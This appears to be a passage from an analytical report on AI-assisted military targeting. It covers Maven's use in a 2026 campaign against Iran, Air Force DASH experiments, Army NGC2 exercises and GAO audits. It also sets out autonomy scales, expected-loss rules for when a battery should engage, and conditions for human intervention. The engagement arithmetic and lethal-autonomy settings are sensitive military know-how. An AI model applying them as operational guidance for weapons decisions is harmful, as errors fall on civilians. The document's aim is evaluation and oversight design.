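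If the errors coincide fully, both sensors miss the same targets and mistake the same harmless objects for targets. The second sensor then adds nothing, and either rule gives the original 80% and 5%. Real pairs fall somewhere between independence and full coincidence. The middle row below assumes the halfway point, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sensors' errors.

| Errors of the two sensors | Alert if either fires | Alert only if both fire |
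|---|---|---|
| Independent | 96% detected, 9.75% false alarms | 64% detected, 0.25% false alarms |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 88% detected, 7.4% false alarms | 72% detected, 2.6% false alarms |
| Fully coinciding | 80% detected, 5% false alarms | 80% detected, 5% false alarms |

Requiring both sensors to agree lowers the false-alarm rate, and this is the benefit that correlated errors reduce most. At a correlation of 0.5, false alarms are about ten times as common as a designer would expect after assuming the sensors were independent. Similar training data can cause this kind of correlation.

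The number of harmless objects also matters. Suppose that the coastal network tracks 1,000 objects in a night and 20 of them are attacking drones. One sensor finds 16 of the drones and raises 49 false alarms. If two independent sensors are used and either can raise an alert, they find about 19 drones but raise about 96 false alarms. Requiring both to fire cuts the false alarms to two or three but misses about seven drones. A sensible designer might use the first rule to decide where to send a camera and the second to decide what to recommend for attack.

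In the coastal network, however, the camera drones film only objects that the radar-track classifier has picked out. They can correct its false alarms, but they cannot catch a drone it mislabelled as a bird, because nobody sends a camera to look. To reduce misses, some of the camera drones would have to search on their own.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The largest claims about a working network concern Maven, which the Pentagon has used since February 2026 in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee on 14 May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks.

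Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, wrote in one passage that the systems had cut targeting from days to seconds, and in another that they had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting across the Middle East command from weeks to hours. Both could be true, since getting several headquarters to agree on a set of strikes takes longer than producing one recommendation. But he did not define either period or say how it was measured.

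Stanley also reported a four-fold rise in users and a total of more than 50,000. This shows that people have adopted Maven, but not that they make better decisions with it. Although Stanley said that "The question now is not whether it works", his figures don't establish whether Maven works, because they include no comparison with a similar campaign fought without it.

CSIS reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as had been possible before Maven. A year before the war, Central Command told GAO that techniques from a Pentagon experiment had increased tenfold the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours. The CSIS comparison may rest on that earlier estimate. Even if the comparison is right, the number of strikes on an opening day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range and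 how many targets planners prepared beforehand.

Accounts of Maven also include two older figures, 1,000 recommendations an hour and 20 people doing the work of 2,000. Both come from *Building the Tech Coalition*, in which CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, studied how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

The first number, 1,000, began as an aim. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes CSET as calling it "the ultimate goal" for soldiers and the system to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, an article from the time of the war, says Maven can already nominate up to 1,000 targets.

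A commander who personally made 1,000 decisions an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each, but reported rates are much lower. According to GAO, the corps's targeting team processed 55 targets a day in support of a real operation, and officials believed more advanced AI might raise this to 5,000 a day. The 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran average about 42 an hour for all US forces together.

According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, 20 soldiers using Maven in exercises matched the efficiency of the 2,000-strong cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares performance in exercises with performance in a war. A fair comparison would give both cells the same number of targets and the same checks to carry out. It would also count people outside the cells, such as the engineers who, Stanley says, were placed alongside Maven's users by the Maven team.

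None of these figures measures accuracy, civilian harm or what would have happened without the system. A total of targets struck includes mistaken strikes, and the strike that hit a school at Minab during the war shows how much that can matter. Outsiders could judge accuracy only if the Pentagon published how many of the targets turned out to be what its staff had believed they were. Judging civilian harm would require investigations to establish how many civilians were killed or injured per strike, and the same figure for earlier campaigns.

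### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has come closer to controlled trials. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series, held in Las Vegas, teams of programmers from companies and the Air Force itself spend a week or two building software tools for one small part of battle management. Military crews then work through simulated problems with and without the tools.

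ExecutiveGov reports that in the first experiment, in 2025, the tools helped crews judge which actions against an object were permissible, possible and desirable. The colonel in charge told AFCEA that average decision time fell by a factor of seven and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions. The software and the people made errors at about the same rate.

The second experiment dealt with choosing a weapon for a known target. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, 2025) reports that the AI tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone. The tools were again about as accurate as people. In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and the department says one change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%. In *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as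 lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader* (Blumenstein, 2025), Major General Robert Claude, then leading the project, admitted that some of the machine-made plans were viable "and some were not".

In the third experiment, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to write courses of action, which are outline plans that might combine bombers, refuelling aircraft, jamming and cyber operations. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met the same standard.

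| Experiment | Task | Time | Share of valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Judge which actions are open against an object | Seven-fold cut in the average | Errors on par with people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon | Under 10 seconds for the software | On par with people; 70% in one case |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write an outline plan | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for people | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
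| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, choose weapons and write plans, in sequence | One participant: five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure published |
| DASH, reported September 2026 | Battle management by a joint Air Force and Space Force crew | No figure published | No figure published |

The experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, added several caveats to the third result in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training and put them under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations but not the other fields involved. They also worked with unclassified substitutes for the networks and weapons data they knew. Beforehand they had read about 20 pages of new material, which many then forgot or misremembered.

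People had prepared the same material for the software. The company behind the best tool had converted all the data to a common form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its algorithm. Organisers introduced weather effects, such as closed airfields, by hand. Ohlund said that none of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use.

The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the 97% belongs to the best of several tools, while the 48% describes people's options in general. The best human crew may have done much better than 48%, and the average tool much worse than 97%, but the Air Force's account gives neither number. "Valid" also means only that evaluators considered a plan workable, since nobody could test it against a real enemy.

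Going from 19 minutes to less than one is a cut of about 95%, but Ohlund described the recommendations as "up to 90%" faster. The two figures may cover different parts of the work, but the Air Force does not explain the difference. Writing courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps that the Air Force lists for producing an executable plan. If every step took 19 minutes, cutting one of them to a minute would shorten the whole process by about 7%.

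The May 2026 experiment, MASH, is the most relevant to a system of systems because it connected separate tools. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that an orchestrator from the Air Force Research Laboratory linked three programs from different companies in sequence. The first identified objects, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the third generated plans. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Ohlund's claim that integrating such tools can speed up the kill chain.

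The analysis was still under way when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop, and he reported only early trends towards faster decisions and more options. One captain said a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and with the tool they could do five or six such tasks in that time, though by then they had also had a week's practice. The Air Force has not published how often an error in the first program led to one in the last, which is the information a buyer of connected systems would need most.

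Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reported on a further round in September. According to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, laboratory software recorded measurements during runs with and without the companies' tools. This design could measure a gain, but the only results in the Air Force's account are participants' favourable impressions.

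### The Army's desert exercise

The U.S. Army has tried its own system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), in the field. NGC2 gives headquarters and soldiers shared data and applications, along with the radios and computers to run them. During the Ivy Sting exercises in Colorado, the 4th Infantry Division trained AI models to examine sensor data and nominate targets, and the commander decided whether to order fire. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, reports that storage and computing power are almost unlimited at high-level headquarters but scarce near the front.

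In July 2026 about 10,000 soldiers took NGC2 into the Mojave Desert for ten days of exercises against an opposing force. Afterwards the Army claimed that NGC2 had shortened the kill chain and let soldiers attack more targets in less time. U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) gives no times, target numbers or comparison with the older systems to support this. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the system "functional but not optimized".

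Soldiers at the exercise valued seeing one another's locations in real time and liked some of the AI applications, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), whose reporter spent four days there. But they also complained of frequent lost connections and of applications that did not display all the data they needed. Equipment overheated, and some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

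Officials declared the exercise a success on the day it ended. The Army's test command had also given a favourable evaluation of an earlier Ivy Sting event, held in January and February 2026. But GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that the testers noted the event had not stressed the communications equipment to full capacity. They left testing of how blocked and degraded networks affect the data layer to later events. The exercises therefore provide good evidence about what breaks, and evidence that a division can operate with NGC2. They have not produced a published measurement of how much faster or more accurate a division becomes with it.

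### What auditors could measure

GAO's 2025 audit found that, without a framework, nobody could track CJADC2's progress towards its goals. The original aim was to connect every sensor to every shooter, but a senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely regard this as unrealistic. An October 2024 document replaced that aim with 12 functions, such as tracking targets over time and sharing data with allies.

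Those functions describe what systems should be able to do but provide no way to judge how well the systems do it or which investments help. Officials at several regional and specialist commands could not explain to GAO how their projects contributed to CJADC2. Units that ran experiments gathered lessons, but other units often did not hear of them. The Pentagon requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 for fiscal year 2025.

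GAO recommended a framework with clear guidance and a common way to track progress, a system for sharing lessons, and a full assessment of the obstacles. The Pentagon replied that its existing process for managing groups of programmes could provide the framework as that process matured. GAO still lists all three recommendations as open.

GAO's August 2026 audit of NGC2 is more favourable about the Army's method, because the Army collects soldiers' feedback and changes the design in response. But the Army had no detailed schedule for equipping its 11 divisions and four corps by 2032, and no estimate of NGC2's lifetime cost. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone costs more than $1 billion, according to Army officials. Without that estimate, the Army cannot weigh any saving in staff or time against what the system costs. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations.

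### Which gains the evidence supports

The Air Force has shown time savings on single planning steps in simulation. The savings appeared in all three 2025 experiments, which covered different tasks, and the reported differences are too large to be due to small timing errors. The evidence would be stronger if the Air Force published the number of trials and let outsiders examine the data. Connected tools could plausibly also save time across a whole operation, as Stanley claims for Maven, but no public measurement confirms this.

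The results on errors are weaker. Software performed about as well as people in the first two experiments, and the best tool did much better in the third, on problems that were unusually hard for the people. These results show that faster planning isn't always worse, but they don't establish that networks make fewer mistakes in war, where the enemy hides, deceives and jams.

The United States has shown that it can bring much more data to one screen. There are credible examples of this improving decisions, such as the joined supply and planning systems, but no published comparison. The claim that it saves staff is unproven, because it depends on comparing an exercise with a war.

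### Where more data and more options add work

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review those for one problem and almost 17 hours for all 20. If only 70% of the solutions were valid, the officer would have to find about 90 invalid ones among the 300 for each problem.

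Extra sensors can have a similar effect. In the coastal example, alerting when either of two sensors fires raises the number of alerts in a night from 65 to about 115. If the officer takes two minutes to check each one, the checks take almost four hours instead of a little over two, and about three more drones are found. For the port, finding those drones may be well worth the officer's extra time.

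Some work also shifts to people not counted in the headline figures. Before DASH 3, the developers of the best tool had the briefing documents in advance, so they could tidy the data. In a war, new reports arrive all day in different forms, and somebody has to keep preparing them. If a new application lacks some of the data soldiers need, they must look for the rest elsewhere and may have to check two systems for a time.

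Software can save the officer time by ranking the options and showing only a few. The options it leaves out help only if the program has used them to find a better one. The Air Force could test the ranking in a future experiment by recording how often the officer was shown the option that expert judges preferred.

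## How is a level of autonomy chosen for each part and for the whole?

A program that ranks an officer's options and leaves most of them off the screen makes part of the decision. Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to describe how much of a decision a machine makes, at first with one scale for the whole machine and later with a separate setting for each of its functions.

### Scales of autonomy

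The best-known scale of autonomy comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who published it in 1978 in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Its ten levels run from a computer that gives the operator no help to one that acts regardless of the operator's input.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
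| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and chooses whether to tell the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

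Level 5 puts a human in the loop and level 6 a human on the loop.

The scale covers choosing and acting, so it is hard to apply to a machine that finds and identifies aircraft unaided but cannot fire at them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer chooses a level for each.

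In the invented coastal network, information gathering is highly automated because the camera drones choose among themselves which one will film a track. Analysis is also highly automated, because nobody reviews the classifier's labels. Deciding is at level 5, because the pairing program recommends an engagement and the officer approves it. Acting is highly automated, because the battery guides the interceptor by itself after the officer's approval.

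Parasuraman and colleagues propose that designers choose the levels by looking first at how they affect people's workload, awareness of the situation, tendency to stop checking, and loss of skills. Reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions come second. The effects on people come first because automating a task also changes the work that remains for them.

### The objection to fixed levels

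In 2012 the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, recommended that the Pentagon stop trying to define levels of autonomy. The board argued that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. It also objected that a system can be at several levels at once, because it carries out many functions at the same time, some with a person in the loop and some without. And when managers use the levels to plan development, a higher level looks like progress whether or not the mission needs it.

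The board wanted designers to write down which decisions the person makes and which the computer makes, for each phase of a mission and each rank of user. It also wanted them to state the trade-offs in their designs. For example, software tuned to the situations its designers expect gives more precise results in those situations but performs worse in others.

Researchers argued over the same question in a journal issue in 2018. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, David Kaber, an industrial engineer, opened the debate with a list of objections, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarised the replies. Missy Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems.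 Neelam Naikar objected that levels describe who does a task now but not who else could do it, which matters when conditions change.

Some researchers defended levels. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that a trade-off model could answer some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplified parts of it and elaborated others. The model holds that more automation improves results while the machine works but worsens them when it fails. Mica Endsley considered levels useful but wanted a broader model that included other design factors, such as the interface.

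The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), published while Endsley was the service's chief scientist, keeps levels of autonomy but sets them separately for each function and expects them to change during a mission. This answers much of the board's objection, which applies most strongly to a single number describing a whole vehicle for a whole flight.

Researchers still dispute whether a level of autonomy predicts how well people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with Kaber that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ frustratingly from what happens in practice. A level is therefore useful for stating what a machine may do, but a trial with officers is needed to find out whether they can supervise it at that level.

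### The limits that commanders set

A level of autonomy does not specify where, when or against what a machine may act. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen distinguishes platform autonomy (what a weapon can do by itself once activated) from mission autonomy (what people have decided it should do, and within what constraints). His examples include Phalanx and Goalkeeper, automatic guns that have defended ships since before modern AI. They find and shoot at incoming objects unaided, but only those whose speed and angle of approach fall within limits that operators have set.

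Commanders can set six kinds of limit. The values below are an invented example for a night when the coastal battery has permission to fire without asking.

| Setting | Example for the battery | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Over water, 3 to 20 km from the port | Where a mistake can happen |
| Duration | Six hours, then a commander must renew permission | How out of date the commander's judgement can become |
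| Target type | Drones and missiles, never a track with a civil aircraft's signal | What the battery may attack |
| Number of engagements | Four, then stop and ask | How often one error can repeat |
| Confidence threshold | A score of at least 0.9 | How doubtful a single target may be |
| Lost contact | Hold fire, except at missiles heading for the port | What the battery does when nobody can reach it |

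The limits on area, duration and number still hold when the software that identifies targets is wrong, but the limits on target type and confidence are only as reliable as that software. Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time when its confidence score is 0.9, and the battery fires four times at tracks that just reach that score. On average, 0.4 of those shots will be mistakes. But if the classifier has taken a flock of gulls for a drone swarm, all four may be mistakes, and only the limit on number prevents a fifth shot.

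These limits matter more for a weapon that searches a wide area. A loitering munition flies a pattern until its sensors find something in a general class, such as an enemy radar, and then dives on it. The person who launches it does not know which object it will hit, so they exercise most of their judgement in choosing the area and the target type.

Loss of contact is the hardest case to plan for. A drone can return home, circle and wait, finish its current task, or carry on choosing targets. If drones always return home, an enemy can force them away by jamming their communications, but if they gain autonomy when they lose contact, jamming also removes human control. A 2012 Pentagon directive, which the U.S. Air Force quoted, allowed semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft that had lost contact to engage targets an authorised operator had already selected, but not to select new ones.

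Setting limits in advance is sometimes the only control available. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory give the examples of jammed communications, threats that arrive too fast, and more machines than people can supervise. They add that in such cases commanders must think through the legal and moral contingencies before the mission. They also list abort criteria, the conditions under which a machine must stop.

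### Changing a setting during an operation

A level of autonomy that suits one situation may not suit another. Under adjustable autonomy, people or software can change a machine's freedom to act while it is working. The U.S. Air Force calls this flexible autonomy and lists five considerations that favour giving a machine more freedom: operators can trust it with the task in that situation, they can check its performance as it works, a mistake would do little harm, the task needs the machine's speed or would otherwise put people in danger, and operators can understand and predict its behaviour.

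These considerations can change within minutes. Cloud may stop the camera drones from checking the classifier's labels, and the late ferry increases the harm a mistake could do. In either case, the battery should have less autonomy, even though its software and record haven't changed.

Modest evidence suggests that adjusting the level of autonomy during work helps. A review for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that these adjustments generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. They also helped operators notice failures and recover from them, though the research was limited. The results may not carry over to a battle, where, unlike in a control room, an enemy may try to provoke the wrong adjustment.

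In most cases, the Air Force wants the person to decide when to use autonomy. It makes exceptions when the person is unconscious or out of contact, when there is no time (as with an incoming missile), and when disaster is imminent. F-16 fighters already have software that takes control at the last instant before the aircraft would hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot.

In a network, it also matters who makes the change. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) proposes three tiers, in which system designers write the basic logic, operational commanders set the mission's limits, and supervisors in the field can override or halt the system. On the coast, the officer might be able to tighten any limit at once, while only the joint commander could loosen one. Software might be allowed to reduce its own autonomy but never increase it. Tightening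 a limit can also be dangerous, since an officer who switches the battery to "ask first" during a missile attack may leave the port undefended. The change should therefore appear at once on the screens of everyone it affects.

More settings also give people more to remember. If each of the six limits has three values, the battery has 729 possible configurations (3⁶), too many for any crew to practise. The Air Force guidance recommends having few modes and displaying them clearly. A force could follow it by preparing four or five named configurations, such as "ferry running" or "missile attack", and letting the commander switch between them.

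### A rule for when to engage

Calibrated autonomy means giving a system freedom to act that matches its demonstrated reliability, the situation and the damage an error would cause. Simple arithmetic can combine these three factors. Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, F the damage from engaging a harmless object, and M the damage from missing a hostile one.

If the battery engages, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it holds fire, the expected cost is pM. Engaging is better only when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to:

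p > F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on how bad a wrong engagement is relative to a miss. If a wrong engagement is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. For a track that might be an airliner, a commander might consider a wrong engagement 1,000 times as bad, which puts the threshold at about 0.999. A single threshold for every kind of track would therefore be too high for some and dangerously low for others.

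A third choice, often available, is to have a person look first. Suppose an officer watching camera-drone footage catches three quarters of the machine's errors. Review also lets a fifth of the hostile targets through, because the officer wrongly rejects some and others get past during the check. If F is nine times M, the expected loss from reviewing is (1 − p) × 9/4 + p/5, in units of M.

| True probability that the track is hostile | Engage at once | Hold fire | Review first |
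|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.60 | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.22 |

Reviewing is the best choice when p is between about 0.74 and 0.97. Below that range the battery should hold fire. Above it, the battery should fire without review, because the harm from losing hostile targets during review outweighs the benefit of its corrections. Review therefore replaces the single threshold of 0.9 with two. The range between them is narrower for a tired officer who catches only a quarter of the errors, so the right setting for the machine depends partly on the reviewer's measured performance.

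### When the machine's confidence is wrong

The rule depends on the true probability that a track is hostile, but the battery has only a score. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.95, but only 80% of tracks with that score are hostile. A designer who trusts the score and uses the simple threshold of 0.9 will let the battery engage, anticipating an expected loss of 0.45. The actual expected loss is 1.8, compared with 0.8 for holding fire and 0.61 for reviewing first.

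At a reported score of 0.95, reviewing gives the lowest expected loss whether or not the score is accurate. Overconfidence does the most harm above 0.97, where a designer following the rule would remove the review. If the reported score is 0.99 and the true rate is 0.80, the expected loss per engagement is 1.8, twenty times the 0.09 calculated from the reported score.

Engineers can check calibration by collecting many tracks with similar scores, finding out what each object was, and counting how many the system classified correctly. A hundred tracks will usually give the true rate to within several percentage points, which is enough to tell 0.95 from 0.80. Telling 0.99 from 0.97 takes several hundred. The highest scores, which a force would rely on to fire without review, are therefore the hardest to check.

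A classifier that was well calibrated in a test can also be badly calibrated in use, even if its software hasn't changed. Suppose the test contained 1,000 hostile and 1,000 harmless tracks, and 190 of the hostile and 10 of the harmless ones scored about 0.95. The score was accurate, since 190 of those 200 tracks were hostile. But suppose the classifier is then used on the coast, on a night with 20 hostile and 980 harmless objects that look like those in the test. At the same rates, about four hostile tracks and ten harmless ones will score 0.95, so the battery should hold fire on a track with that score because it has only a 28% chance of being hostile.

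The classifier's supplier can correct for this if somebody estimates how common hostile objects are on the coast. That estimate changes with the threat, so it needs an owner and a date, like any other setting. An enemy can also exploit it. If the supplier raises the estimate during a week of heavy attacks, every harmless object will get a higher score the following week, even if the attacks have stopped.

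### When review comes too late

A sea-skimming missile travelling at 300 metres a second arrives 50 seconds after radar detects it 15 kilometres away. If the interceptor must launch 20 seconds before impact, the officer has 30 seconds in all to decide. A camera drone could not reach the missile in that time, and a two-minute check would end long after impact. Waiting for the review would let every hostile missile through, so it would be no better than holding fire.

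The choice is again between engaging and holding, and the simple threshold applies. A missile that hits a fuel terminal may kill many people, so M is larger than it is for a slow drone. If the commander has closed the area to other aircraft, there is little else at that height and speed to hit by mistake, which raises p. If F and M are equal, the battery should fire when p exceeds 0.5.

Ships' automatic guns are used on this reasoning. The crew exercises its judgement when it sets the gun's limits and switches it on. After that, the gun may fire before anyone could assess the target. Schraagen points out that these guns also destroy friendly objects that match the limits. Land-based systems carry a similar risk. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft after the batteries' software misclassified both as missiles. CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws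 lessons from these shootdowns.

The argument covers only threats that leave no time for human intervention. A permission written for missiles should therefore not extend to a slow drone an hour from the coast just because both appear on the same screen. The limits on speed and direction distinguish the two cases.

### What the rule leaves out

If a commander considers a miss twice as bad as a wrong engagement, the threshold for firing falls to one third. The battery would then fire at objects that were probably harmless. The law of armed conflict does not permit this. Attackers must take feasible steps to verify that a target is military, however bad they consider a miss. They must first exclude forbidden actions and use the arithmetic only to choose among those that remain.

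Somebody also has to choose F and M. The army, which would answer for a wrong shot, may set the ratio of F to M at 20, while the port authority, which would suffer from a miss, may set it at 2. The thresholds are then about 0.95 and 0.67. Measurement can't settle this disagreement, so someone with the authority to choose should do so openly. Otherwise an engineer will make the choice by picking a number for the software.

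The rule treats each track separately. A battery with six interceptors facing thirty drones has to save some interceptors, and a shot that is worthwhile on its own may not be if it leaves the battery empty. An enemy who learns the threshold can send cheap decoys that score just above it. The rule also offers only three actions, but the officer may also be able to radio a warning, jam a drone or move a ship out of the way.

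These omissions limit the rule, but it is still useful. To apply it, a designer has to state how bad each error is, whether the score is accurate, and how well the reviewer performs, which a bare setting of 0.9 doesn't show.

### Why the whole has a different level from its parts

Many planned networks give machines freedom in the early steps and keep a person for the last. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes one such US plan, in which uncrewed aircraft fly and manoeuvre with varying independence while human flight leads verify and consent to any use of weapons. Annett and Giordano recommend the same division, with more latitude for machines to sort sensor data and immediate human approval for engagement. They also warn against calling a whole system autonomous just because some of its functions are.

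The opposite mistake is to call a whole network human-controlled because a person approves the last step. In the coastal example, three automated steps determine which tracks the officer sees. On the night with 1,000 tracks, 20 of them are attacking drones. If each step passes on 90% of the hostile tracks it receives, about 15 of the 20 reach the officer's list (20 × 0.9³) and about five do not.

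For the 15, the network works at level 5, because the battery cannot fire without approval. For the five, the software has in effect withheld fire without notifying anyone, which is level 9 or 10. The network therefore has different levels of autonomy for engaging and for not engaging. The officer can prevent a wrong engagement but cannot correct a missed threat, so even an officer who never made a mistake would let a quarter of the attack through.

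Making one part more cautious can reduce human control of the whole. Suppose the navy starts requiring a crew member to approve each camera flight. The drones' level of autonomy falls, but they film fewer tracks. The pairing program then relies almost entirely on the classifier's score, and the officer has less film to use in questioning a recommendation.

The Defense Science Board observed that as individual parts gain autonomy, coordination between roles and ranks becomes the critical issue. Boardman and McNeish warn that people can have control over a single system yet lose it at the level of the system of systems, and they call for a new assessment when individual systems are combined. Schraagen's distinction is also harder to apply here, because he assigns the mission's constraints to people, but an agent that decides which tracks deserve attention is setting part of the mission.

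### Assigning authority across the chain

A commander can avoid these mistakes by starting with the outcomes of the whole network and working back to the parts. One method, which combines the schemes above, has six steps.

1. Name the outcomes that matter. On the coast these are shooting at something harmless and letting an attack through. For each, name the person who answers for it.
2. Trace each outcome back along the chain and list every step at which software could cause it. Include steps that only sort, delay or discard.
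3. For each of those steps, find a later point at which a person could notice the error and still reverse it. If there is none, treat the step as acting alone for that outcome, however harmless it looks.
4. Rule out unlawful actions, then use the costs, the tested calibration and the reviewer's measured performance to choose between holding, reviewing and acting.
5. Set the limits for the chain. If three batteries each have permission for four engagements, the chain has permission for twelve, and one bad label could use them all.
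6. Name who may loosen each limit, and repeat the exercise whenever an owner changes a part.

The third step makes the biggest difference on the coast. Unreviewed labels seemed harmless to the air force, but if the classifier labels a drone "bird", no person would catch the error later. The method still lets the classifier label tracks, but no longer lets it hide them.

| Part | What it may do alone | What a person keeps |
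|---|---|---|
| Radar-track classifier | Label and score every track | The officer sees every track heading for the port within 10 km, whatever its label |
| Camera drones | Send five of the six to tracks with high scores | The navy can recall them all; the sixth films tracks drawn at random from those that did not reach the officer |
| Pairing program | Rank the tracks | The officer can open the list of tracks it left off |
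| Interceptor battery | Fire at missiles within the preset limits | The officer approves every other engagement |

The random filming is for measurement, because it covers too few tracks to stop an attack. If about 950 tracks a night never reach the officer and five of them are hostile, a drone that films 50 of the 950 at random has about a 24% chance of finding at least one hostile track. Over seven such nights, the chance rises to about 85%. Finding one would give the commander evidence that the classifier is missing attackers, which the officer's list cannot provide.

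The drawbacks of this arrangement are that the officer has more tracks to look at and the navy gives up a sixth of its filming capacity on busy nights. The joint commander cannot order the navy to agree, so the settings in the second row depend on negotiation.

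## What must be true for a person to be able to intervene?

An officer's power to refuse a launch, or a navy's power to recall its drones, gives people control only if they can use it when something goes wrong. To intervene, a person must notice the problem, understand it well enough to choose a remedy, have the authority to apply that remedy, have a control that works, and have time for all of this. If any of these conditions is missing, the person can't change the outcome. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human in the loop may be "ornamental", giving the appearance of control without affecting the decision.

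### How a network weakens each condition

Faults are hard to notice when every part seems to be working. Command centres commonly use dashboards that show a subsystem as green when it meets its own operating standards. Scherrenburg, in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, gives the example of a missile defence that can respond by itself once all its subsystems show green. On the coast, the classifier would show green while labelling gulls as drones, because its software is running normally. None of the four lights indicates a disagreement between the parts, such as film of gulls attached to a track labelled "drone".

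Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. In its classic form, as War on the Rocks (2026) describes it, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. Omissions are harder to notice than errors, because when the software has left the alternatives off the list, as it can on the coast, nothing prompts the commander to question the list.

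The officer also has to work out where a fault began. If a light aircraft tops the list of attackers, the classifier may have mislabelled it, the camera drones may have filmed a different object, or the agent in the pairing program may be using something it stored last week. Each cause needs a different remedy. Richard and colleagues add that people who supervise an adapting system need more than a single training course, because they must keep updating their understanding of it.

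An officer has authority only over the parts of the network that their own service owns. If the air force's classifier goes wrong at three in the morning, an officer from another service has to find someone in the air force who may act. The owners could agree beforehand that anyone on duty may pause any part, but only its owner may restart it. The officer could then stop the classifier quickly, but one service could also interrupt another's sea rescue.

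A control works only if the order arrives and means the same thing to the sender and the receiver. For US air-defence crews, "cease fire" stops new launches but lets missiles already in the air continue, while "hold fire" also means destroying missiles in flight. If a translator between two systems converts both orders into one "stop" message, a missile that the officer meant to destroy may keep flying.

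A network also reduces the time a person has to intervene. Data take seconds to pass through each part, and when agents delegate to other agents, a mistake can spread before it appears on anyone's screen. Richard and colleagues report that, in studies of people supervising remote machines, the time available was consistently one of the best predictors of whether a person took over successfully, and often mattered more than experience.

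### A budget of 40 seconds

The intervention window is the time between the first sign that something is wrong and the last moment at which a person can change the outcome. For example, an officer approves a coastal battery's engagement of a slow track labelled "drone", and the battery fires. Forty seconds before impact, a civil aircraft's identification signal appears beside the track. The battery can destroy its interceptor in flight, but only on the officer's order.

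| Step | Seconds needed | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the signal | 10 | 30 |
| Rebuild the picture: which track, which interceptor, what else is nearby | 15 | 15 |
| Decide | 8 | 7 |
| Send the order and have the battery carry it out | 4 | 3 |

The three spare seconds are no longer than one refresh of the officer's screen. If the officer spends five seconds looking at a second alarm, such as a camera drone's low-power warning, the order takes effect two seconds after impact.

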